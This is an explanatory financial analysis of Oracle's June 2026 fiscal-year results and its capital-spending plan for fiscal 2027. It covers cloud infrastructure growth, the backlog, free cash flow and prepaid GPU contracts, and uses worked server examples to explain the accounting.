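# Oracle's June 2026 results and its capital-spending plan for fiscal 2027

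## What is Oracle's cloud business, and how did it come to spend so heavily?

Oracle is a technology company based in Austin, Texas. It was founded in 1977 and, according to Morningstar's *Oracle Corp*, sold the first relational database built on SQL, the standard language for querying tables of data. Large companies still use Oracle's databases to process their transactions. Oracle also sells software for accounting, personnel and supply chains. It now runs a cloud infrastructure business too, which fills data centers with servers and rents out their computing power, increasingly to companies that train and run AI models.

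On June 10, 2026, Oracle reported record results for its fiscal year and said it would spend far more on AI data centers the next year. Its shares fell sharply the next day. Its yearly capital expenditure (capex), the money it spends on long-lived assets such as servers and chips, had already grown at least sevenfold in two years.

Oracle's fiscal 2026 ran from June 1, 2025 to May 31, 2026, according to its *Form 10-K* (2025), so more than half of it fell in 2025. Oracle reports quarterly results in September, December, March and June, and the June report also covers the full year.

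### What Oracle sells

In its cloud business, Oracle runs the computers and customers use them over the internet. Oracle has two cloud lines, applications and infrastructure, alongside its older businesses. The table shows their size in fiscal 2025, the last full year before the events described here, using revenue figures from Oracle (2026).

| Business line | What the customer gets | Revenue, fiscal 2025 | Growth on the year before |
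| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud applications | Business programs that Oracle runs, by subscription | $14.3 billion | 10% |
| Cloud infrastructure (OCI) | Computing power, storage and networks for rent | $10.2 billion | 50% |
| Software | Licenses for databases and other programs, with support | $24.7 billion | 0% |
| Hardware | Servers, storage and related products | $2.9 billion | −4% |
| Services | Consulting and technical help | $5.2 billion | −4% |

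Nearly all the growth came from the cloud, and most of that from infrastructure. In the quarter ending November 30, 2025, infrastructure revenue overtook applications revenue for the first time, at $4.1 billion against $3.9 billion. Oracle's cloud business was still small compared with Google's and Amazon's. In mid-2025, Constellation Research's *Oracle Cloud’s annual revenue run rate exiting Q4 nears $27 billion* compared that run rate, which covers both infrastructure and applications, with more than $49 billion a year for Google's cloud and more than $117 billion for Amazon's.

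The old business needs much less capital than the new one. A program is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy. When Oracle sells one more database license, the customer often supplies the machines, and Oracle's costs are mostly the salaries of the people who write, sell and support the program. Customers then pay for support year after year, and Oracle needs few new assets to keep earning that money. Support brought in $19.5 billion in fiscal 2025, and substantially all support customers renew, according to Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026).

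Computing power can't be copied the way software can. A customer that wants to train a model on thousands of GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI, needs thousands of physical chips, and Oracle usually has to buy them before it can charge for them. To double its revenue from this business, Oracle must roughly double its equipment. Cloud applications fall somewhere in between, because Oracle sells the program rather than raw computing power but runs it on its own infrastructure.

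Oracle does not publish how much of its capital spending goes to each line of business, and it does not track assets by business. The closest evidence is in its running costs. In fiscal 2026, the expenses of the combined cloud and software business rose by $5.8 billion, which Oracle attributed mainly to a $5.7 billion increase in infrastructure expenses.

Capex also excludes much of the cost of a data center. Oracle generally leases its data centers and buys the equipment inside them. Fortune (2025) reported that Doug Kehring, Oracle's principal financial officer, told analysts in December 2025 that the leases cover the land, buildings and power. Safra Catz, chief executive until that autumn, had called the arrangement "asset pretty light". Leasing keeps the buildings out of capex, but Oracle still has to pay the rent from the cash its business produces.

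### Profit and cash: the case of a $100 server

Most of the argument about Oracle depends on the difference between profit and cash, which an invented example can show. Suppose a firm buys a server for $100 and rents it out for five years at $30 a year. Ignoring taxes and interest, its only other costs are $4 a year for power, space and staff.

The $100 is capex. Accountants spread it over the server's working life, here at $20 a year, rather than deducting it all from the first year's profit. This yearly charge is called depreciation. The firm's profit in the first year is therefore $30 less $4 less $20, or $6.

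Depreciation uses no cash, so the firm's operating cash flow, the cash its operations produce before capex, is $30 minus $4, or $26. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, which is $26 minus $100, or minus $74. The firm has made a profit of $6 but must find $74 from savings, lenders or shareholders, even though its accounts are correct. Over the next four years it takes in $26 a year and buys nothing, so by the end of year five total profit and total free cash flow are both $30.

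Now let the firm grow, buying one server in the first year, two in the second and four in the third.

| Year | Servers running | Profit | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | $6 | $26 | $100 | −$74 |
| 2 | 3 | $18 | $78 | $200 | −$122 |
| 3 | 7 | $42 | $182 | $400 | −$218 |

Profit rises sevenfold while the cash shortfall triples. Whether this is a good business depends on what the servers will earn in their later years, which the table does not show. If the first customer leaves after year three and the next one will pay only $10 a year, that server brings in $90 of cash over its life, less than its price. The $6 profits of the early years would then have been too high.

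A contract removes some of that doubt. If the customer signs for the full five years, the firm starts with $150 of remaining performance obligations (RPO), which is contracted revenue that the firm has not yet recognized. After a year of service, RPO is $120. RPO, often called the backlog, measures future revenue. It is neither cash nor profit, because the firm still has to buy and run the server, and collecting it depends on the customer's ability to pay.

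GAAP is the standard set of American accounting rules, and non-GAAP earnings are a company's own version of its profit, with certain costs left out. If a firm earns $6 before counting $2 of shares given to staff, its GAAP profit is $4 and its non-GAAP profit can be reported as $6. Guidance is the company's own forecast, and consensus is the average forecast of the analysts who follow it. A firm that forecasts a profit of $6 and earns $6 has met its guidance, and it has also beaten the consensus if the consensus was $5.50.

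Oracle's non-GAAP figures exclude stock compensation, restructuring costs and the amortization of intangible assets, most of which came with companies it bought. Fiscal 2025 earnings were $4.34 a share under GAAP and $6.03 on Oracle's measure. Both measures count server depreciation, so spending on equipment eventually lowers both. They also include one-time investment gains. In the quarter to November 2025, non-GAAP earnings per share rose 54%, but Oracle (2025) noted that a $2.7 billion pre-tax gain on the sale of its stake in the chip company Ampere had lifted the figure.

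### From $7 billion to $21 billion

Oracle's capital spending was modest for most of its history as a software company. The cash-flow statements in EdgarTools' *Oracle Corp* show $2.1 billion for fiscal 2021 and $8.7 billion for fiscal 2023. In fiscal 2024, capital spending fell to $6.9 billion while operating cash flow was $18.7 billion, leaving nearly $12 billion of free cash flow.

Oracle was already signing the contracts that changed this. In its results for that year, Oracle (2024) said it had signed the largest sales contracts in its history over the previous two quarters because of demand for training large language models. In the final quarter alone, it signed more than 30 AI contracts worth a total of over $12.5 billion, including one with OpenAI. RPO reached $98 billion. Catz expected revenue growth to speed up as OCI's capacity began to catch up with demand, which implied that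 Oracle had sold more computing than it could yet deliver.

Capex tripled to $21.2 billion in fiscal 2025. Operating cash flow rose to $20.8 billion but no longer covered capex, so free cash flow was minus $0.4 billion. Oracle still reported net income of $12.4 billion because, as in the server example, most of its equipment spending had not yet been deducted from profit. Depreciation that year was only $3.9 billion. Oracle also kept signing new contracts, worth more than $48 billion in the quarter to February 2025, and named OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Nvidia and AMD among its cloud customers.

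### How the forecast for fiscal 2026 doubled

On June 11, 2025, Oracle first told investors what it would spend in fiscal 2026, and it raised the figure twice in the following six months. The last column of the table is Oracle's actual capex over the four quarters before each report.

| Date of report | RPO | Capex guidance for fiscal 2026 | Capex, previous four quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
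| June 11, 2025 | $138 billion | Over $25 billion | $21.2 billion |
| September 9, 2025 | $455 billion | About $35 billion | $27.4 billion |
| December 10, 2025 | $523 billion | About $50 billion | $35.5 billion |
| March 10, 2026 | $553 billion | $50 billion | $48.3 billion |

Catz said in June 2025 that the spending was needed to meet demand from the backlog (*Earnings call transcript*, 2025). She described the backlog's infrastructure bookings as noncancelable and said Oracle was scheduling some customers for later dates because it lacked capacity. About a third of the $138 billion backlog would become revenue within twelve months. Oracle (2025) said RPO was likely to grow by more than 100% over the full year.

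Oracle's backlog more than tripled in one quarter. In September, Oracle (2025) reported an increase of $317 billion from four contracts with three customers, of which OpenAI's was by far the best known. Based on these contracts, Oracle forecast that its cloud infrastructure revenue would grow from $18 billion in fiscal 2026 to $32 billion, $73 billion, $114 billion and $144 billion in the following four fiscal years. Oracle said most of that revenue was already in the backlog.

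Catz raised the capex guidance to about $35 billion on the same day, citing the growth of RPO. An analyst at the bank TD Cowen asked how much capex Oracle would need to serve the new contracts over the next few years. Her answer, in AlphaStreet's *Oracle Corporation (ORCL) Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), covered only the current year. She said spending might come in a little above $35 billion, which would be good news because it would mean Oracle had received more data-center floor space to fill. She also argued that the spending was less risky than it looked, since Oracle installs equipment only shortly before it starts to generate revenue. Larry Ellison, the chairman, gave the example of a customer that had just tested and accepted a giant data hall in a week, when the process could have taken a couple of months.

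In December Oracle reported another $68 billion of remaining performance obligations (RPO), with new commitments from Meta and Nvidia among others, and raised its capital-spending guidance by $15 billion, to about $50 billion. According to AllMind's *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, Oracle said it would soon have capacity for the vast majority of the new bookings and could therefore turn them into revenue sooner. It expected this to add $4 billion of revenue in fiscal 2027, so most of the revenue from these contracts must come later.

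Oracle's account that its spending follows its contracts fits the order of events better than the amounts. Between June and September, RPO grew by 230% and the capex guidance by 40%. Between September and December, RPO grew by only 15% and the guidance by 43%. The supply of finished data-center space seems to have set the pace of spending, as Catz implied in her remark about floor space. If so, Oracle had probably not yet bought most of the equipment for the summer's huge contracts, and its capex had further to rise even without new customers.

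Between June 2025 and March 2026, Oracle's capex forecast for fiscal 2026 doubled, while its revenue forecast for the year hardly changed, going from at least $67 billion to $67 billion. Investors who had wanted the spending to pay off within the year had to look to fiscal 2027, for which Oracle was by March forecasting revenue of $90 billion.

In its March report, the last before June, Oracle (2026) left capex guidance at $50 billion and reported that RPO had risen by a comparatively modest $29 billion. The contract terms were new. For most of the new AI business, customers had either paid in advance for the GPUs or agreed to buy the chips themselves and supply them to Oracle, so Oracle did not expect to raise more money for it. Kehring spoke of an "uncoupling" of capex from Oracle's own need for capital (Fortune, 2026).

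Oracle still had to pay for the equipment it had already committed to. Over the four quarters to February 2026, its operations produced $23.5 billion of cash and its capex was $48.3 billion, a shortfall of $24.7 billion. Its debt had passed $100 billion, and in February it had announced a plan to raise up to $50 billion more in debt and equity. About $39 billion of the capex fell in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, which left about $11 billion for the final quarter under its guidance. The March release did not include a capex forecast for fiscal 2027.

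## How good were the results Oracle reported on June 10, 2026?

Oracle beat the forecasts narrowly on revenue and by more on earnings. About half of the earnings beat came from a one-time investment gain. Cloud infrastructure revenue nearly doubled. Cloud infrastructure costs far more to deliver than software, but Oracle protected its profit by holding down its other costs.

### The quarter against the forecasts

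Estimates of the consensus differed little. AP's *Oracle* (2026) gave revenue of $19.08 billion and adjusted earnings of $1.96 a share for the quarter that ended on May 31. Kamboj's *Oracle 2026 revenue seen rising 17% on Cloud surge* (2026) gave revenue of $19.1 billion, and Miami Herald's *Oracle fiscal Q4 2026 earnings due June 10* had the same two figures to within $20 million. Oracle had issued guidance in March, and the revenue ranges in the table apply the growth rates it forecast to the previous year's figures.

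| June 2026 report | Oracle's March guidance | Consensus | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total revenue | $18.9–19.2 billion | $19.1 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Cloud revenue | $9.8–10.1 billion | – | $9.9 billion |
| Non-GAAP earnings per share | $1.96–2.00 | $1.96 | $2.11 |
| The same, without one-time gains | – | – | $2.03 |

Revenue was about 0.5% above the consensus estimate and near the top of the range Oracle forecast in March. Cloud revenue grew 47%, in the lower half of the forecast range of 46% to 50%. The midpoints of the two ranges implied about $9.1 billion in revenue from Oracle's older, non-cloud businesses, which brought in $9.3 billion. Those businesses therefore explain why total revenue was slightly above the middle of the guidance.

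Oracle reported non-GAAP earnings of $2.11 a share, 15 cents above the consensus, but noted that this included one-time net investment gains. Without them, it said, earnings were $2.03 a share, which is 7 cents above the consensus and 3 cents above the top of the guidance. The $2.03 figure is fairer to compare with the consensus, since analysts could hardly have predicted the timing and size of such gains.

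Oracle named two sources of one-time gains in fiscal 2026: the sale of its stake in Ampere and its warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) in Bloom Energy, a fuel-cell maker that is due to supply power to some of Oracle's data centers. The Ampere sale fell in the quarter to November 2025, so the gain in the June report probably came from Bloom. That gain was 8 cents a share, or about $230 million after tax.

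Even if all of the extra $0.1 billion of revenue had been pre-tax profit, it would have added less than 3 cents a share to earnings. Most of the remaining 7 cents must therefore have come from lower costs than analysts expected, or from items such as interest and tax.

### Where the growth came from

Cloud infrastructure accounted for 85% of the increase in Oracle's revenue over the same quarter a year earlier.

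| Business line | Revenue, quarter to May 2026 | Change in dollars | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud infrastructure | $5.8 billion | +$2.8 billion | 93% |
| Cloud applications | $4.1 billion | +$0.4 billion | 10% |
| Software | $6.8 billion | −$0.1 billion | −2% |
| Hardware | $0.9 billion | +$0.1 billion | 9% |
| Services | $1.5 billion | +$0.2 billion | 13% |
| Total | $19.2 billion | +$3.3 billion | 21% |

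Infrastructure growth had sped up in every quarter of the year, from 55% to 68%, 84% and then 93%. Some of that growth came from Oracle's databases rather than AI computing. Mike Sicilia, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said on the earnings call that cloud database revenue had grown 29% (Moomoo, *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference call*). That was fast for a mature product but well below the growth rate for infrastructure as a whole.

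Applications were less impressive, with growth slowing to 10% from 13% in the previous quarter. When a Barclays analyst asked about the slowdown on the call, Sicilia replied that deferred revenue from applications, which customers have paid or owe for future service, was up 16%. That is some evidence that the slowdown was temporary, though applications grew by 10% again in the following quarter.

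Software revenue fell because new license sales dropped 6% while support revenue was flat. Oracle attributed the decline to customers moving from software on their own machines to its cloud. If so, part of the cloud's growth replaces lost software revenue, so total revenue growth of 21% is a better guide to the company's progress than cloud growth of 47%.

In fiscal 2026, revenue rose 17% to $67.4 billion, in line with Oracle's guidance of $67 billion and the $67.3 billion consensus that Kamboj reported. Cloud infrastructure revenue rose 77% to $18.1 billion, matching the $18 billion Oracle had forecast the previous September. Cloud applications revenue grew 11% to $15.9 billion. Together, the two made up just over half of Oracle's revenue, up from 43% a year earlier.

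One-time gains raised Oracle's full-year earnings much more than its fourth-quarter earnings. Non-GAAP earnings for the year were $7.63 a share, up 27%, but without the gains they were $6.83, up 13%. Underlying earnings per share grew more slowly than revenue over the year, but in the fourth quarter they grew 20% and revenue grew 21%.

### What moved profit

The income statement, which follows GAAP, shows how $3.3 billion of extra revenue became $1.2 billion of extra profit before tax.

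| Item, $ million | Quarter to May 2026 | Quarter to May 2025 | Effect on pre-tax profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 19,184 | 15,903 | +3,281 |
| Cloud and software costs | 5,224 | 3,343 | −1,881 |
| Hardware and services costs | 1,448 | 1,397 | −51 |
| Sales and marketing | 2,068 | 2,306 | +238 |
| Research, development and administration | 3,057 | 3,121 | +64 |
| Amortization of intangible assets | 431 | 544 | +113 |
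| Restructuring and other | 823 | 83 | −740 |
| Interest expense | 1,438 | 978 | −460 |
| Non-operating income | 675 | 20 | +655 |
| Profit before tax | 5,370 | 4,151 | +1,219 |

The largest change was the 56% rise in the cost of running the cloud and supporting software. Revenue from those businesses rose by $3.0 billion and their direct costs by $1.9 billion, so 62 cents of each additional dollar of revenue went to delivering the service. A year earlier, these costs took 24 cents of the average dollar. The additional revenue is profitable after direct costs, but much less profitable than the existing revenue was.

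Much of the added cost is depreciation, which rose from $3.9 billion to $7.6 billion in fiscal 2026. Direct cloud and software costs rose by $6.0 billion that year. The spending described in the previous section had begun to count against profit.

Interest expense rose 47% in the quarter. For the year, it rose 29% to $4.6 billion. In its annual report, Oracle (2026) attributed the full-year increase mainly to higher average borrowing.

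Non-operating income helped Oracle's results by more than the 8-cent gain. It totaled $675 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, and the gain accounted for roughly $300 million of that before tax. More than $300 million came from other sources. Some of this was probably interest on cash that Oracle had raised but not yet spent, since its cash had nearly tripled over the year to $31.3 billion. Non-operating income also includes gains on investments held for staff's deferred pay, but an equal operating expense cancels them.

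### How cost cuts offset a lower gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. Oracle's fell by about five percentage points over the year, according to Hilary Maxson, its chief financial officer. Her figure matches the income statement, where direct costs rose from $29.50 of every $100 of revenue in fiscal 2025 to $34.20 in fiscal 2026.

But overheads (sales and marketing, research and development, and administration) fell by almost the same amount, from $35 of every $100 of revenue to $30. Oracle's GAAP operating margin, the share of revenue left after all operating costs, therefore stayed at 31%. The non-GAAP margin fell by less than a percentage point, to 43%.

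Oracle's overheads rose slightly over the full year, from $20.1 billion in fiscal 2025 to $20.2 billion in fiscal 2026, so "cost cuts" is a loose description. Sales and marketing spending fell by $320 million, but research and development spending rose by $412 million. Overheads shrank as a share of revenue because revenue grew by $10 billion.

Overheads fell by about $300 million, or 6%, in the final quarter, mostly because sales and marketing spending fell 10%. Gross margin was again five points lower than a year earlier, at about 65%, but the non-GAAP operating margin rose slightly, to 45%.

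Those savings came largely from employing fewer people. Oracle's workforce fell by about 21,000 over the fiscal year, or 13%, to about 141,000, Verdict reported from the annual report. The reasons Oracle gave included changes in strategy and its own wider use of AI. In March, Oracle said that AI coding tools let it build more software with smaller teams. Its research budget grew 4% over the year and fell 2% in the final quarter, which is only weak evidence that these tools have produced savings so far.

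Restructuring, mostly severance pay, cost Oracle $1.8 billion in fiscal 2026. The final quarter accounted for $823 million of that, ten times as much as the same quarter a year earlier. Non-GAAP earnings exclude this cost but include the resulting savings on wages. Analysts' estimates normally do the same, so the comparison with the consensus is fair. Including the restructuring cost would have lowered the quarter's earnings by about 22 cents a share, three times the amount by which they beat the consensus when the investment gain is excluded.

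Investors can reasonably ignore the restructuring charge and still count the savings if the restructuring is over, but Oracle also had restructuring costs in fiscal 2025, and its annual report allows for more. A company that cuts staff every few years has a recurring expense, even if each round is a separate plan. GAAP earnings, which include the charge, were $1.45 a share for the quarter, up 21%.

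Oracle's profit grew even by the strictest of these measures, but its free cash flow for the year was minus $23.7 billion.

### Guidance for fiscal 2027

Oracle expected revenue to grow 27% to 29% in the next quarter, the first of fiscal 2027, with non-GAAP earnings of $1.72 to $1.76 a share. MarketBeat (2026) converted those growth rates to revenue of $19.0 billion to $19.3 billion, against a consensus estimate of $19.0 billion. It put the earnings consensus at $1.61 a share, but that average may include estimates on a different accounting basis, so the gap probably overstates how far the guidance beat expectations.

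The forecast drop in earnings from $2.03 a share is partly seasonal. Oracle sells most software licenses in the last quarter of its year, and it usually counts the whole price as revenue when the customer can download the program. License revenue was $1.9 billion in the quarter to May and $0.7 billion in the next. Oracle's costs barely change with license sales, so when those sales fall, profit falls by almost as much.

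Oracle confirmed its full-year revenue guidance of $90 billion and raised its earnings guidance to $8.05 a share. It had given the revenue figure in March, when it also said that demand would let it "comfortably meet and likely exceed" its forecast growth. That remark could be read as a hint of a higher revenue forecast, but Oracle did not raise the forecast in June, although its contracted backlog had grown to $638 billion. A larger backlog is compatible with an unchanged forecast because new contracts have to wait for capacity.

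The forecast revenue of $90 billion would be 34% more than in fiscal 2026. Earnings per share of $8.05 would be 18% more than the $6.83 Oracle earned without one-time gains, which is about half the growth rate of revenue, and 6% more than the $7.63 it reported. Maxson expected gross margin to fall again and operating costs, apparently the same overheads as before, to decline slightly in dollars. She also expected revenue and earnings growth to speed up in the second half of the year, as more data-center capacity opened.

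Analysts did not fully adopt these forecasts. *Oracle (NYSE:ORCL) Updates FY 2027 Earnings Guidance* (Edgeman, 2026) gives the consensus for fiscal 2027 just before the September results as revenue of $89.5 billion and earnings of $7.75 a share. The revenue estimate was close to Oracle's forecast, but the earnings estimate was 30 cents lower, which suggests either doubt about Oracle's costs or, again, a mixture of accounting bases.

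### The September outcome

On September 10, Oracle (2026) reported first-quarter results for fiscal 2027 that exceeded its June guidance on both measures. The table's September consensus for the quarter comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026).

| | June guidance | Consensus before the September report | September result or new guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-quarter revenue | $19.0–19.3 billion | $19.13 billion | $19.3 billion (up 30%) |
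| First-quarter non-GAAP earnings per share | $1.72–1.76 | $1.74 | $1.92 |
| Fiscal 2027 revenue | $90 billion | $89.5 billion | At least $90 billion |
| Fiscal 2027 non-GAAP earnings per share | $8.05 | $7.75 | $8.10 |

Revenue was again only slightly better than expected, while cloud infrastructure growth reached 121%. Earnings beat the consensus by 18 cents a share, partly because the non-GAAP tax rate fell to 16.9% from 20.5% a year earlier (Oracle, 2026). At the previous year's rate, earnings would have been about $1.84 a share, still well above the guidance.

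Cost cuts were still supporting Oracle's profit. Direct cloud and software costs rose 77% and interest expense rose 55%, while spending fell 12% on sales and marketing and 4% on research and development. Gross margin fell seven points from a year earlier to about 60%, but the non-GAAP operating margin held at 42%. Restructuring charges were just $94 million, so the savings continued after most of the severance charges had stopped. This is the best evidence that the effect of the cost cuts behind the June results lasted more than one quarter.

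Oracle's new full-year guidance was cautious. First-quarter earnings were 18 cents a share above the middle of Oracle's range, but Oracle raised its full-year forecast by only 5 cents. Its implied forecast for the remaining three quarters therefore fell by about 13 cents, from $6.31 to $6.18.

For the second quarter, Oracle forecast revenue growth of 30% to 34% and earnings of $1.85 to $1.93 a share. If it hits the midpoint of both ranges, it needs revenue growth of about 36% in the second half to reach $90 billion for the year. To reach $8.10 a share, it needs second-half earnings growth of only about 12%, after about 27% in the first half. The revenue forecast still fits Maxson's June prediction of a stronger second half, but the earnings forecast no longer does. Oracle may have left itself room to beat its forecast again. If not, it expects the costs of its new data centers and a larger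 number of shares to absorb most of the benefit of faster sales.

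## How much did Oracle plan to spend, and how far was that above expectations?

Oracle's capital spending in fiscal 2026 was $55.7 billion, $5.7 billion more than it had forecast. For fiscal 2027 it forecast $90 billion to $95 billion, while analysts had expected about $70 billion. Oracle said customers' advance payments and the timing of its dealings with manufacturers would cover $20 billion to $25 billion of the planned spending. That left about $70 billion for Oracle to fund itself, close to the total analysts had expected.

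### The overshoot in fiscal 2026

Oracle's March forecast implied about $11 billion of capex in the final quarter. Oracle spent about $16.5 billion, about 50% more, which put capex for the full year 11% over the forecast.

John DiFucci, an analyst at Guggenheim, raised the extra spending on the June earnings call and mentioned the sharp rise in component prices, especially for memory. Clay Magouyrk, who is co-chief executive with Sicilia, replied that component prices had not caused the increase and that it was largely due to timing. He said part of his job was to spend the money a little faster so that revenue could start sooner. CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings* reports that he blamed higher component costs as well as faster spending. Moomoo's transcript is machine-generated and misspells his name, but in it he rejects the price explanation twice in one answer, so CRN probably misunderstood him.

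Oracle's later deliveries fit his account. In the quarter to August it delivered 850 megawatts of AI capacity, almost three times as much as in the quarter to May, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Oracle would have had to order much of the equipment for that capacity in the spring.

The balance sheet also suggests that equipment was arriving quickly. The book value of Oracle's property and equipment rose by $56.4 billion in fiscal 2026, after $7.6 billion of depreciation, so Oracle added about $64 billion of assets. That is $8 billion more than its capex, which counts only cash paid. Oracle's unpaid bills to suppliers also more than doubled that year, to $11.0 billion. Some of the $8 billion may be leased equipment, but Oracle had probably also received several billion dollars' worth that it had not yet paid for. It would then pay those bills in fiscal 2027.

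Magouyrk's explanation is plausible for the spring quarter, but higher component prices may still have raised the plan for fiscal 2027. He also said that Oracle fixes the price of a contract only when it knows its own costs, and otherwise lets the price move with them. That protects Oracle's margin, but higher equipment prices still raise its capex. If a $100 server now costs $120, Oracle must spend the extra $20 at the start, while the customer pays more over the following years. In September, Magouyrk agreed that equipment was getting more expensive and said Oracle was charging more to make up for it.

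If the overshoot was only a matter of timing, it should have reduced fiscal 2027 spending by $5.7 billion. Outsiders can't check this because Oracle hadn't published an earlier forecast for that year. Fortune reported that Kehring, then in charge of Oracle's finances, had told analysts in March that he would discuss the next year's capital spending once fiscal 2026 was over.

### The plan for fiscal 2027 against the forecasts

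Analysts therefore had no company figure to work from, and reported consensus forecasts differed by about $4 billion. Reuters' *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026) put the consensus at $67.66 billion, based on data from LSEG. SiliconANGLE's *Oracle’s AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats* (2026) put it at $71.77 billion.

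| Consensus for fiscal 2027 capex | Oracle's net figure, about $70 billion | Oracle's reported figure, $90–95 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $67.66 billion (Reuters) | 3% above consensus | 33–40% above consensus |
| $71.77 billion (SiliconANGLE) | 2% below consensus | 25–32% above consensus |

SiliconANGLE put the consensus it cited next to the net figure, which makes the plan look slightly smaller than expected. *Oracle spending plans make investors nervous* (Bowman, 2026) compared a forecast of nearly $72 billion with spending of "up to $95 billion".

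Bowman's comparison is the better one because analysts' capex forecasts normally refer to reported capex, the figure in the cash-flow statement. Oracle introduced net cash capex on the same day as the plan, so analysts could hardly have used it in their earlier forecasts. By Bowman's comparison, the plan was $18 billion to $27 billion above the consensus.

Some analysts may still have had something close to the net figure in mind. Oracle had said in March that most of its new AI contracts would not require it to raise more money, so an analyst could easily have concluded that the GPUs for those contracts would stay out of Oracle's capex. That is true if the customer supplies the GPUs, but not if the customer prepays. Even on the June call, Kirk Materne of Evercore ISI asked Maxson to clarify whether the $70 billion left out the prepaid deals.

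Oracle's planned capex exceeded the consensus by about the same amount as the $20 billion to $25 billion that Oracle did not expect to fund itself. An analyst who had forecast $70 billion of capex and no prepayments had therefore already assumed that Oracle would need about as much cash for equipment as it now planned to use.

Morningstar's *Are we as bullish on Oracle as the market?*, apparently written after the backlog jumped in September 2025, forecast that capital spending would peak at $88 billion by fiscal 2030. Oracle now planned to exceed that amount in fiscal 2027, three years earlier.

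### Prepaid contracts and customer-supplied hardware

The $100 server from the first section can show how these contracts work. The customer again wants it for five years, and Oracle again pays $4 a year to run it.

- Under an ordinary contract, Oracle buys the server and the customer pays $30 a year.
- Under a prepaid contract, the customer pays $100 at the start and $10 a year. Oracle uses the $100 to buy the server.
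- With customer-supplied hardware, the customer buys the server for $100 and pays Oracle $10 a year to house and run it.

| First year | Ordinary contract | Prepaid contract | Customer-supplied hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash Oracle receives from the customer | $30 | $110 | $10 |
| Operating cash flow | $26 | $106 | $6 |
| Reported capex | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Net cash capex | $100 | $0 | $0 |
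| Free cash flow | −$74 | $6 | $6 |
| Revenue | $30 | $30 | $10 |

Over five years, Oracle ends up with $30 of free cash flow in all three cases. The cases differ in who has to provide $100 at the start. In practice, a customer who pays early would probably want a discount.

When a customer prepays, Oracle counts the cash in its operating cash flow and records it as deferred revenue. It then buys the GPUs and reports their full price as capex. Once the service starts, Oracle recognizes the $100 as revenue at $20 a year, but it receives no more cash for that part of the price. If the customer pays long before the service, accounting rules treat the payment partly as a loan to Oracle, so Oracle's accounts describe these payments as having a "significant financing component".

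Oracle's capex does not include GPUs that the customer supplies. Oracle's revenue is also lower, because it charges only for housing and running them. It probably still has to buy some equipment. Magouyrk said on the June call that a working cloud needs ordinary computing, storage and security systems as well as GPUs.

Oracle usually reports the two arrangements together, which makes them easy to confuse. In September, Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked about new contracts that did not require additional capex. Magouyrk corrected him, saying the contracts required no additional cash from Oracle but clearly still involved capital expenditure. He also described an arrangement in which suppliers let Oracle pay for equipment as its own customers pay.

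The prepaid and customer-supplied portions of Oracle's large AI contracts totaled $75 billion by June, according to Oracle (2026). Much of that came from the final quarter, when Oracle signed $67 billion of AI infrastructure contracts, most of them with customers who were prepaying or supplying the hardware. Maxson said margins on these contracts were at least as good as on the others.

The meaning of the $75 billion figure is not entirely clear. Materne treated it as about 12% of the $638 billion backlog. But Oracle's release refers to the hardware "portions" of the contracts, while Magouyrk spoke of the contracts themselves. If the $75 billion includes GPUs that customers buy themselves, the value of those GPUs is not Oracle's revenue and does not belong in the backlog.

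Readers also can't simply subtract the $75 billion from Oracle's planned capex. The sum probably covers several years, and capex never included the customer-supplied part. By the end of May, Oracle had reported only $4.6 billion of these prepayments in its cash flow.

### What the $20 billion to $25 billion consists of

Press accounts disagree about what explains the gap between reported and net capex. Reuters described it as "repayments" from customers and noted that Maxson had not said how quickly they would come. The Next Web's *Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres in a single year* attributed it to prepayments for components. SiliconANGLE described it as customer prepayments plus timing effects.

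SiliconANGLE was right, because Maxson's prepared remarks referred to "customer prepayments and timing impacts" of $20 billion to $25 billion, and she said reported capex would be higher by that amount. A prepayment for components would be money Oracle paid to suppliers, which would not reduce its outlay. A repayment would reach Oracle after it had bought the equipment, rather than before, as a customer prepayment does.

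"Repayments" in Moomoo's transcript of Maxson's answer to Materne is probably a software error for "prepayments", since she went on to explain that Oracle collects the money from customers up front.

Components do contribute to the timing effects, which may explain The Next Web's version. Outside manufacturers build most of Oracle's cloud equipment, and Oracle sometimes buys the components and supplies them to the manufacturer. If a manufacturer pays Oracle $60 for chips in May and sells Oracle the finished server for $100 in July, Oracle holds the $60 for two months before handing it back as part of the server's price.

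Oracle classes some of these receipts and payments as short-term financing. The receipts reduce net cash capex, and the repayments increase it. A customer's prepayment pays for equipment, while a manufacturer's money only delays Oracle's payment. Maxson did not say how much of the $20 billion to $25 billion would come from customers and how much from manufacturers.

### Free cash flow, without counting prepayments twice

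Oracle reported capex of $55.7 billion in its filing for fiscal 2026. Subtracting $3.3 billion of short-term financing and $4.6 billion of customer prepayments leaves net cash capex of $47.7 billion. Maxson rounded the adjustments to about $8 billion and the net figure to $48 billion.

Oracle's free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion, which is $32.0 billion of operating cash flow minus $55.7 billion of reported capex. Using net cash capex instead would give a shortfall of only $15.7 billion, but it would count the $4.6 billion of prepayments twice because operating cash flow already includes them.

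| Fiscal 2026, $ million | Free cash flow | Prepayments counted twice | Prepayments counted once, with net capex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating cash flow | 31,977 | 31,977 | 27,385 |
| Capex | 55,663 | 47,726 | 47,726 |
| Difference | −23,686 | −15,749 | −20,341 |

Using net cash capex requires first subtracting the prepayments from operating cash flow, as in the last column. The result is still $3.3 billion better than free cash flow because it includes the manufacturers' money.

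The prepayments also made Oracle's operations look stronger. Operating cash flow rose 54% in fiscal 2026, but would have risen only 32% without them. All $4.6 billion of the prepayments came in the final quarter. Free cash flow over the previous four quarters improved from minus $24.7 billion to minus $23.7 billion between February and May. Without the prepayments, it would have worsened to minus $28.3 billion.

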